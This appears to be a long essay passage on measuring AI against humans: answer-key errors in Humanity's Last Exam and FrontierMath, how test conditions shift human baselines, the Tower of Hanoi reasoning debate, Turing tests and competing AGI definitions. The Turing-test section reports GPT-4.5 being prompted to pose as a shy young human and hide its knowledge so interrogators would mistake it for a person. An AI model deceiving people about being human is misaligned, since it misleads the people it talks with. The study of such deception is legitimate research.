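Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) extends the same idea to over a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, and a third asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

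The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship of the paper. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that met these criteria. Reviewers with graduate degrees and the organizers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500, plus a private set held back to detect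 memorization.

The designers do not report a human score for the whole exam. The closest they came was recruiting students from top American universities to work through samples of 200 questions. They did this to find faulty questions, and it produced a rate of disagreement with the answer key.

Each question's author claims to know the answer, so the pooled score of all the contributors would be close to 100%, apart from mistakes. "Expert level" on this exam means the level of a different expert for each question. An average contributor wrote two or three of the 2,500 questions, which is about 0.1% of the exam. That person could probably answer others in the same field and guess at some of the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the total, but would be unlikely to get anywhere near half working alone.

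### From 8% to 74.2%

| Date | Model | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% (text questions only) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% (with tools) |

The first three scores come from the designers. The next two come from *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) and from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic reported the 74.2% when it announced Claude Fable 5.2.

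Initial scores were low by design. GPT-4o and o1 were among the models used to filter the questions, so the exam consists largely of questions they had already failed. They scored above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try, which is why the Center for AI Safety and its co-authors warn against reading much into small changes near zero. But DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, also scored low, at 8.5% on the text questions, so the exam was hard for that generation of models in general.

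Some of the rise in scores may also come from looking things up or running code, because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools that the models of early 2025 lacked. The public questions have been online since early 2025, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. For this reason, the designers separately list models released after the questions went online.

Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, argued in January 2026 that the rising scores showed only that models had become better at the kinds of questions the exam contains, and compared this to cramming. They are right that a high score doesn't show that a model could do a specialist's job. The exam's designers also write that high accuracy would not by itself indicate an ability to do independent research, or AGI. But the exam contains closed questions at specialist level in more than a hundred subjects, so getting better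 at them is a large gain in itself. Cramming also can't explain how models solve problems that nobody had solved before.

Within two years, models went from failing nearly all of these questions to answering most of them. They now almost certainly outscore any individual, but we don't know by how much because nobody has measured an individual's score.

### How errors in the answer key limit the score

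All of these scores depend on the answer key being right. The key is harder to check on HLE than on a school exam, because a question's author may be one of very few people able to answer it. The designers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. An AI model marks each response by comparing its final answer with the key. The model is instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer, so it repeats any mistake in the key.

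Suppose the answer key is wrong for a share *e* of the questions. A perfect solver loses the mark on each of those questions, so it scores 1 − *e*. If the key is wrong on 15% of the questions, the perfect solver scores 85%.

Most solvers are not perfect. One that answers a share *a* of the soundly marked questions correctly, and happens to match the wrong key on a share *g* of the faulty ones, scores

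*a*(1 − *e*) + *ge*.

For exact answers, *g* is usually small, because there are many ways to be wrong. It is larger if the solver tends to make the same mistakes as the question's author or has memorized the key. A score well above 1 − *e* is a warning sign, because a solver can reach it only by giving wrong answers that match the key.

Choosing questions that AI models fail raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 30 of them (3%) have a wrong key. Models fail 20% of the 970 sound questions, so the filter keeps 194 of those. It also keeps all 30 faulty questions, because even a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The benchmark then has 224 questions, of which 30 (13%) are faulty. These numbers are invented, but a 20% survival rate is close to HLE's 13,000 out of 70,000 attempts. As models improve, faulty questions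 make up a growing share of those the best models still "miss".

### What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

After two rounds of checking, the designers estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, had argued in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors responded by having several experts review biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected, and they think this explains most of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's. Their argument is reasonable, because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decisive fact or an old paper that the others had missed, but 18% is still a high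 rate of disagreement.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team, based at Alibaba, combined expert review with repeated attempts by AI models. They passed 668 questions without changes, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The sound share of the exam was larger than the 27% that passed unchanged, because many of the corrections were to the written explanation, which isn't used in marking.

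Their before-and-after scores give a better idea of how much the errors mattered. On the text questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% after the corrections, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 39.0% to 46.8%. Both models got only about half of the corrected questions right, so a perfect solver would have gained about twice as much, between 16 and 19 points. By this rough estimate, a perfect solver would have lost nearly a fifth of the marks under the original key, before counting any errors among the 689 uncertain questions.

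| Audit | Questions covered | Share faulty or disputed | Perfect solver's score if all of these have wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' general audit | Sample from all subjects | 15.4% | 85% |
| Designers' review, several experts | Biology, chemistry and health | about 18% | 82% |
| Same review, one objection enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | about 30% | 70% |
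| Estimate from Zhai and colleagues' scores | Text questions | 16–19% | 81–84% |

Disagreement with an answer doesn't prove it wrong, and Zhai and colleagues consulted AI answers while making their corrections, which may have biased some of the new answers towards those that models tend to give. But the two estimates that cover all subjects are close, and suggest a limit of 81% to 85% for the whole exam. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would then correspond to about 87% to 92% of the questions with correct answer keys. At this level, a gap of a few points between two models may be due more to the faulty questions than to a difference in ability.

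The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis replaced the full exam with HLE-Diamond in its index in October 2026. Its new scores aren't directly comparable with its earlier ones, because it had been using only the 2,158 questions without images, and 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions have images. The refined set should have a higher limit, but like the original, it has no human score.

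### When the model corrects the marker

FrontierMath had the same trouble, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it released a version that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4, and GPT-6 Astra's 98% would have been possible only after the corrections.

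The human competition took place before this clean-up. If its 23 problems had errors at the same rate, about ten were faulty, and some teams may have lost marks for correct answers or wasted time on a problem with no sensible answer. The errors may have affected o4-mini in the same way, so the 19% and the 22% are both probably a little low.

AI models can expose errors in easier exams too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models on three multiple-choice statistics exams and reviewed every question that at most one model answered correctly. Most of the flagged questions were hard or relied on a picture, but two of the 25 on a high-school exam had the wrong answer in the key.

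This way of finding errors is biased, however, because researchers recheck a question when models disagree with the answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody rechecks the question, and the model keeps a mark it should have lost. Corrections found this way nearly always raise AI scores. A fair audit would also check a random sample of the questions that models appeared to get right, as the designers' random samples of HLE did to some extent.

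### Marking without human solvers

Researchers don't need an answer key when a solution is much easier to check than to find. For example, finding the factors of a large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. The checker doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, or even know whether anyone can.

Epoch AI uses this approach for a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, each with a program that tests proposed solutions. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), models get four attempts at each problem. Epoch AI records each solution the program accepts, but adds the problem to the headline score only after a mathematician confirms the solution.

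Many questions in mathematics call for a proof instead of a number or an object, and a wrong proof can look convincing. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, solves this by checking every step mechanically. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Lean to build a benchmark from the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest. An AI has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. People still have to check that the Lean version of the question matches the original, but they don't need to follow the proof to mark it.

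GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, at the same time as it was scoring 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Both scores should be read with the same care as HLE's 8%. The 68 problems had to be open in August 2026, so the selection excluded everything that people or earlier AI systems had already solved. This puts the human score at zero by definition, but comparing 3% with that zero is unfair to mathematicians, who had not all worked on these problems. Some problems stay open because few people have tried them, rather than because they are very hard.

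A benchmark of open problems also changes as people and machines solve them. By late October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions found with or without AI. Every solution was more recent than the training data of the models tested so far, so none of those models could have memorized it. Later models may have some of the solutions in their training data.

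These methods work best in mathematics and in programming, where a computer can run the code and test the result. Other subjects often have nothing comparable. Among the HLE mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues did not pass at the first stage, they judged 60% of the answers correct and 37% wrong, and left about 4% undecided. In physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, they confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers and left around two-thirds to three-quarters undecided. This partly reflects which experts they had available. They limited their corrections to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could settle disagreements objectively.

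Answers that depend on laboratory knowledge are especially hard to check. HLE deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments because the answers are hard to find online, but this also makes them hard for reviewers to confirm. Tests of practical skill, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, have to rely on agreement among specialists. When specialists disagree, repeating the experiment may be the only independent check.

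## When people fail, how much is due to the way they were tested?

A human score can mislead even when the people tested are suitable and the answer key is correct. A low score may mean that people can't do the task, or that the test kept them from showing that they can. Defenders of AI systems often attribute a model's failures to the test in the same way, and that claim needs the same evidence for models as for people.

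### What a baseline should report

Wei and colleagues based the checklist for their 2025 review on research about measurement in general and AI evaluation. The checklist covers how to design, run and report a baseline. Its main items are the population the participants come from, how many there are, their instructions, pay, time and tools, and the uncertainty of the result.

The way people are tested can change their score. Pay affects which tasks people persist with, and the bonus for each solved ARC-AGI task probably had this effect. Many reports understate how much sample size matters. If 10 out of 20 people solve a task, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 28% to 72%. If 100 out of 200 solve it, the margin is about seven points.

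Some researchers avoid the problem by not reporting a human baseline. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate because it would depend on the modelers' experience, how much time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work first, none of which is standardized. Instead, it lists the expertise each task requires and estimates how long a person would need. That is better than giving an arbitrary number, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* also allows developers to omit a human comparison if they explain why. But readers can't tell whether a typical financial analyst would pass. Testing analysts with and without review, and reporting both results, would be more informative.

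### How viewing conditions change the human score

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell.

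The team then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and tested 100 people online and 20 in person. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short to move one's eyes around it, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. These are the online results:

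| Time with the picture | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the picture | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 outscored people in the first condition but only six did in the last. Seven therefore moved from above human level to below it without any change in the models.

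The full gap of 14 points overstates the problem for ordinary benchmarks, because no one would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as a fair baseline. The bottom two rows are a more realistic comparison, and there the order of picture and question still changed the result by about five points. The answer format mattered more. On 192 questions that originally had more than two options, restoring those options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, largely because guesses were less likely to be right.

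People did worst on V*, a benchmark that tests finding small details in large pictures. The published human score is 98.95%, but participants in this study got 60.6% at best, when guessing would have earned 50%. They couldn't zoom in, and Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to make out on the screen. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did in any condition. Such a result reflects eyesight and screen size more than intelligence. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom on questions like this, or labelling the score as limited by the display.

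### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory can spoil performance without changing what the speaker knows.

The sentence "The nurse the doctor the patient sued hired resigned" is grammatical, but most readers stumble over it. It means that the patient sued the doctor, the doctor hired the nurse, and the nurse resigned. Someone who can write the sentence down and match each noun to its verb has a good chance of working this out, which suggests that readers stumble because of limited memory, not because they lack a rule of grammar.

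The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Firestone argued for "species-fair" tests, in which researchers put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image-recognition systems sometimes confidently label a picture that looks like meaningless static to people. A person can call it static, but the system has to choose from a fixed list of objects. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou found that people who also had to choose from such labels tended to pick the machine's answer more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference came from the answers each could give.

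Unequal help can also distort a comparison. Earlier research had concluded that language models handle nested sentences less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen, then at DeepMind, pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) that the people in that research had received instructions and training that the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less material than the human training, they outperformed the people and handled deeper nesting than the human study had tested. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

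This distinction is easy to abuse, because anyone can blame any failure on the test. Anyone who claims hidden competence should therefore name the obstacle and predict that removing it will raise the score. The remedy also mustn't do the task for the person or machine. Lampinen's prompt meets the first condition and largely meets the second because the models still had to process new sentences.

### A puzzle that most educated adults fail

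A card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1966 shows how hard it can be to apply these conditions to people. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. In *A theoretical analysis of insight into a reasoning task* (1970), Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason gave combined results for 128 people. Only five, or 4%, chose the right pair. Another 59 chose E and 4, and 42 chose E alone.

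Wason's selection task is short, the cards stay in view, and participants don't need specialist knowledge, so the usual excuses don't explain failure well. Yet changing the wording can greatly change how many people solve it. In *The elusive thematic-materials effect in Wason's selection task* (1982), Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing a drinking age of 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, a 16-year-old and a 22-year-old. About 73% correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old, while none solved the abstract version.

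One interpretation is that people can reason about "if" statements and that the letters and numbers hide this ability. But the drinking version also changes the task from finding out whether a rule is true to looking for people who break a given rule. The students also knew from experience who breaks drinking laws, so they may have relied partly on memory. The 73% is good evidence that people can apply a familiar social rule, but weak evidence that they can apply the same logic to unfamiliar material.

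This leaves two defensible human baselines for what looks like one skill. An AI that solved half of these puzzles would score far above the typical student on the abstract wording but well below the typical student on the other wording. A test designer who wants to measure abstract logic should use the 4% baseline, even though it makes people look bad.

### Do AI failures deserve the same allowance?

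In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that AI "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, break down on hard problems. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

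The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, though they were well under their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning ability did not generalize to harder problems.

#### Output limits

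In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributed the models' failures to the test. The models had to list every move, but they can write only a limited number of tokens (word fragments). Lawsen also showed that some of the largest river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models had received zero for not solving them.

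The second criticism was correct, and the Apple team dropped those puzzles from its analysis. But the output limit does not explain the Hanoi results well. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks require about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000, enough for 12 disks. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and a decision to stop early does not explain errors made before stopping.

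#### Human error

Many people would also fail to list 255 moves without a mistake. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, conceded this in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but replied that people invented computers to handle large, tedious problems. He thought such models were very unlikely to lead to AGI if they couldn't solve a puzzle that an AI program had solved in 1957.

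This reply compares the model with a conventional computer program instead of a person. That comparison is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long calculation, but it doesn't show that the model reasons worse than a typical adult. The Apple paper doesn't show whether it does either, because it reports no human scores on its puzzles.

Long puzzles also punish small errors severely. If each move has the same chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is that number multiplied by itself once for every move:

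| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A solver who understands the method perfectly but slips once in a hundred moves will therefore seem to collapse between five and ten disks.

The real models don't fit this calculation. A first error after about 40 moves suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on longer puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. At each step, a model has to pick out the few relevant items from everything written so far, and it does this slightly imprecisely. The imprecision builds up as the text gets longer,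 and the model makes a mistake once the imprecision passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise and one for the number of plausible wrong answers. Over about 200,000 prompts, it matched the accuracy of three models well on most of eight repetitive tasks, though it failed on one.

This account also fits a result that the Apple team used against its critics. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but when the team turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, the collapse came slightly earlier. The noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe is inside the model's calculations, so turning off random token choice would not remove it.

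#### What happens when researchers remove the obstacle

If the problem is carrying out the moves, models should do much better when they don't have to write a long list in one go. Researchers have tested this in three ways, with different results.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small. The Apple team objects that using a program avoids the reasoning it wanted to test, as using software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The models did write the programs themselves, but the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise that they may have memorized. The result is good evidence that they knew the method, but little evidence that they could have invented it.

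In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Spanish team split the puzzle into smaller parts, which made each answer shorter. According to The Decoder, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks, but models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed with eight or more.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further. Their system uses a separate model call for each move and shows the model only what it needs for that move. It asks repeatedly until one answer is a set number of votes ahead of every other, and throws away responses with warning signs such as bad formatting. If a model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins by *k* votes with probability

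1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy and a lead of three votes, the system would make about one error in a million moves. A lead of four cuts that to about one in 96 million. The system solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error, and relatively small models without long chains of thought were enough. The experiment shows that errors in carrying out a long list of moves can disappear without a more capable model. It doesn't show that the models could plan the solution, because people had decided how to break it into steps.

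The allowance is therefore justified for the Hanoi puzzle, at least for carrying out a known method. It is harder to justify for river crossing. Models failed even the version with three pairs of people, which can be solved in only 11 moves. A solver that was right on 99% of moves would get all 11 right in about 90% of attempts, so accumulated slips can't explain near-total failure. The Apple team suggests that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. If so, those 2025 models probably lacked a general method for it.

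#### Later models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to shallow pattern matching. But their paper also includes the calculation showing how a small error rate can produce a sharp drop on the Tower of Hanoi. A sudden collapse is therefore consistent with either shallow pattern matching or genuine reasoning with occasional errors.

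The newest models have moved well beyond these. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score jumped when the model could keep its reasoning between moves. This is a clearer example of removing an obstacle, because a general memory feature doesn't solve the games for the model. But for someone who only wants to know whether a system will finish a job, how often it fails matters more than why.

### Why some people must fail a Turing test

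In the Turing test, a person's score depends on the machine they are compared with. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Everyone took part in eight rounds, and 1,023 rounds remained after exclusions.

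Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when its prompt told it to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Llama 3.1 got 56% with the same kind of prompt. Without it, GPT-4.5 got 36% and Llama 3.1 got 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, which shows that interrogators weren't just guessing.

Since the interrogator must choose exactly one of the two, every win for the AI is a loss for a person. The human score is 100% minus the AI's:

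| AI opponent | AI chosen as human | Real person chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |

The people in all three rows came from the same groups and had the same instructions, so their lower score against GPT-4.5 doesn't mean they were worse at conversation. If both players were people, one would still lose each game, and the average score would be 50% however convincing they were. A human score of 27% therefore compares people with one opponent and doesn't measure how well they hold a conversation.

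An earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), avoided this by having each interrogator talk to only one partner and judge whether it was human, so every real person could pass. Interrogators still judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4 and 22% for ELIZA.

The 73% in the 2025 study also compares a carefully prepared AI with unprepared people. Jones and Bergen first tried seven models and five prompts and picked the combinations that worked best. The human players were ordinary volunteers with brief instructions and no coaching. New participants judged the final games, so picking the best combinations didn't inflate the 73%.

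Most interrogators also didn't test the abilities that AGI definitions emphasize. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were more often right when they took a lack of knowledge as a sign of a real person, and GPT-4.5's prompt accordingly included an instruction not to show broad knowledge of the world. A person who showed too much knowledge could therefore fail this test by seeming like a machine.

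## Should AGI mean matching a typical adult?

Even a fair test doesn't settle which people the machine has to match. The most modest answer is the typical adult. People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so a definition of AGI that an ordinary person wouldn't meet seems to describe something other than general intelligence.

### The case for an ordinary standard

Chen, Belkin and colleagues make this argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in the journal Nature. They assume that people have general intelligence. No individual can do every cognitive task, and even experts know their own field imperfectly, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery. They say it requires breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those areas). In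 an article for the University of California, Johnson quotes Chen's complaint that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

The reasoning is sound, but it rules out only extreme definitions. A standard that one adult in ten could meet would still include a great many humans. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, goes further and asks that any definition include at least the average person. It points out that "anything a human can do" sounds like ordinary ability but covers everything Einstein could do. People then describe AGI as AI reaching human level, and call it distant because current models can't do things that almost no human can do. The post calls this dangerous as well as confusing, because it lets people forget how close a very powerful technology is.

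Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, gives a similar reason for his own definition in the company's 2025 podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. If the bar were lower, AI could pass while failing at things we expect of almost anyone, and if it were much higher, many people would fail. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. In December 2025, Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away.

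The LessWrong post uses different labels, which clash with Legg's:

| What the AI can do | LessWrong post | Legg |
|---|---|---|
| Solve new problems, perhaps less well than the average person | Baby AGI | – |
| Reason as well as people, perhaps without long-term memory or perception | Weak AGI | – |
| Everything a typical person can do (for the post, on a computer) | Strong AGI | Minimal AGI |
| Everything the best humans can do | Weak superintelligence | Full AGI |
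| Far more than any human | Strong superintelligence | Superintelligence |

The same system could therefore be "strong" AGI to one and "minimal" AGI to the other. Legg has found that some people who disagree about when AGI will arrive expect the same things to happen and differ only on what "AGI" means.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* also quotes a fuller version, in which AGI could do anything a remote co-worker does at a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder. That is a higher bar, since many adults could not get through medical training, and someone who could learn either profession on request is well above the median. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, adds that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather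 than people picked at random. The median person in a job is usually much better at it than the median adult.

### Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI systems against their "well-educated adult" using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this classification of human abilities from a century of test results, and most modern IQ tests follow it. Each ability is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI. Physical skills are not included. The tasks resemble those in tests for people, such as finding typos, deciding whether two rhythms are the same, or sorting cards by an unstated rule.

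| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

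Both models got zero for storing long-term memories because they learned nothing lasting after training. They also lost points on retrieval for making up facts.

The paper gives total scores for these two models but not for any person, so whether an actual graduate would score 95 or 70 is unknown. A typical adult would probably fall well short of 100, since the sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus integral. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. That standard is probably above most graduates too.

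The scores are also out of date. The Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, the newer of which came out in August 2025. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged that ordinary engineering could supply most of the missing points, but that lasting memory needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. AI has since overtaken the average participant on the ARC-AGI puzzles, one of the gaps the essay discussed. When AI Frontiers reposted the essay, Khoja added that newer models had increased his confidence in the forecast.

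### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues would measure people directly, using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The tasks would be unpublished, and an AI would get a separate percentile for each faculty.

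Burnell and colleagues have so far illustrated this only with hypothetical systems. They say several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, still lack good tests.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine as a workaround that can hide a model's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they accept that this can spoil a memory test. Testing the whole system is better for predicting whether it can do a job, but to identify which ability is missing, it is better to test without tools.

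Burnell and colleagues say that an AI below the median in even one of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", while one above the median in all ten has matched "at least 50% of the human sample". They say that an AI at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone. These descriptions fit people badly, though they seem reasonable for an AI.

### How many people are above the median in everything?

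Half of all people are above the median in any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, a person's chance of being above the median in all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so being above the median in all ten abilities is more common than it would be if the abilities were independent. Suppose that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

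To get this correlation, treat a person's score in each ability as the sum of two parts. One part, *C*, is the same for all ten abilities. The other, *U*ᵢ, is specific to ability *i*. All eleven parts vary independently and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Half of the variance in each score then comes from the common part, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median in ability *i* when

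*C* + *U*ᵢ > 0, which is the same as *U*ᵢ > −*C*.

The curve is symmetric around zero, so −*C* and the ten *U*s are eleven independent draws from the same curve. The person is above the median in everything exactly when −*C* is the smallest of the eleven. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

Other correlations need numerical integration:

| Correlation between each pair of abilities | Share of people above the median in all ten |
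|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) |
| 0.3 | 4% (about 1 in 27) |
| 0.5 | 9% (1 in 11) |
| 0.7 | 17% (about 1 in 6) |
| 1 | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, only one person in eleven, rather than half, would therefore pass a test that required at least a median score in all ten. The others would be below the median in at least one faculty, a shortfall that Burnell and colleagues describe as a significant weakness in an AI. An AI exactly at the median in every faculty would beat 9% of people at everything and lose to another 9% at everything. The remaining 82% would be better than the AI at some things and worse at others. The AI would do at least as well as half of the sample in each faculty, but that half would include different people each time. At the same correlation, only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, so most samples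 would contain nobody who met that standard.

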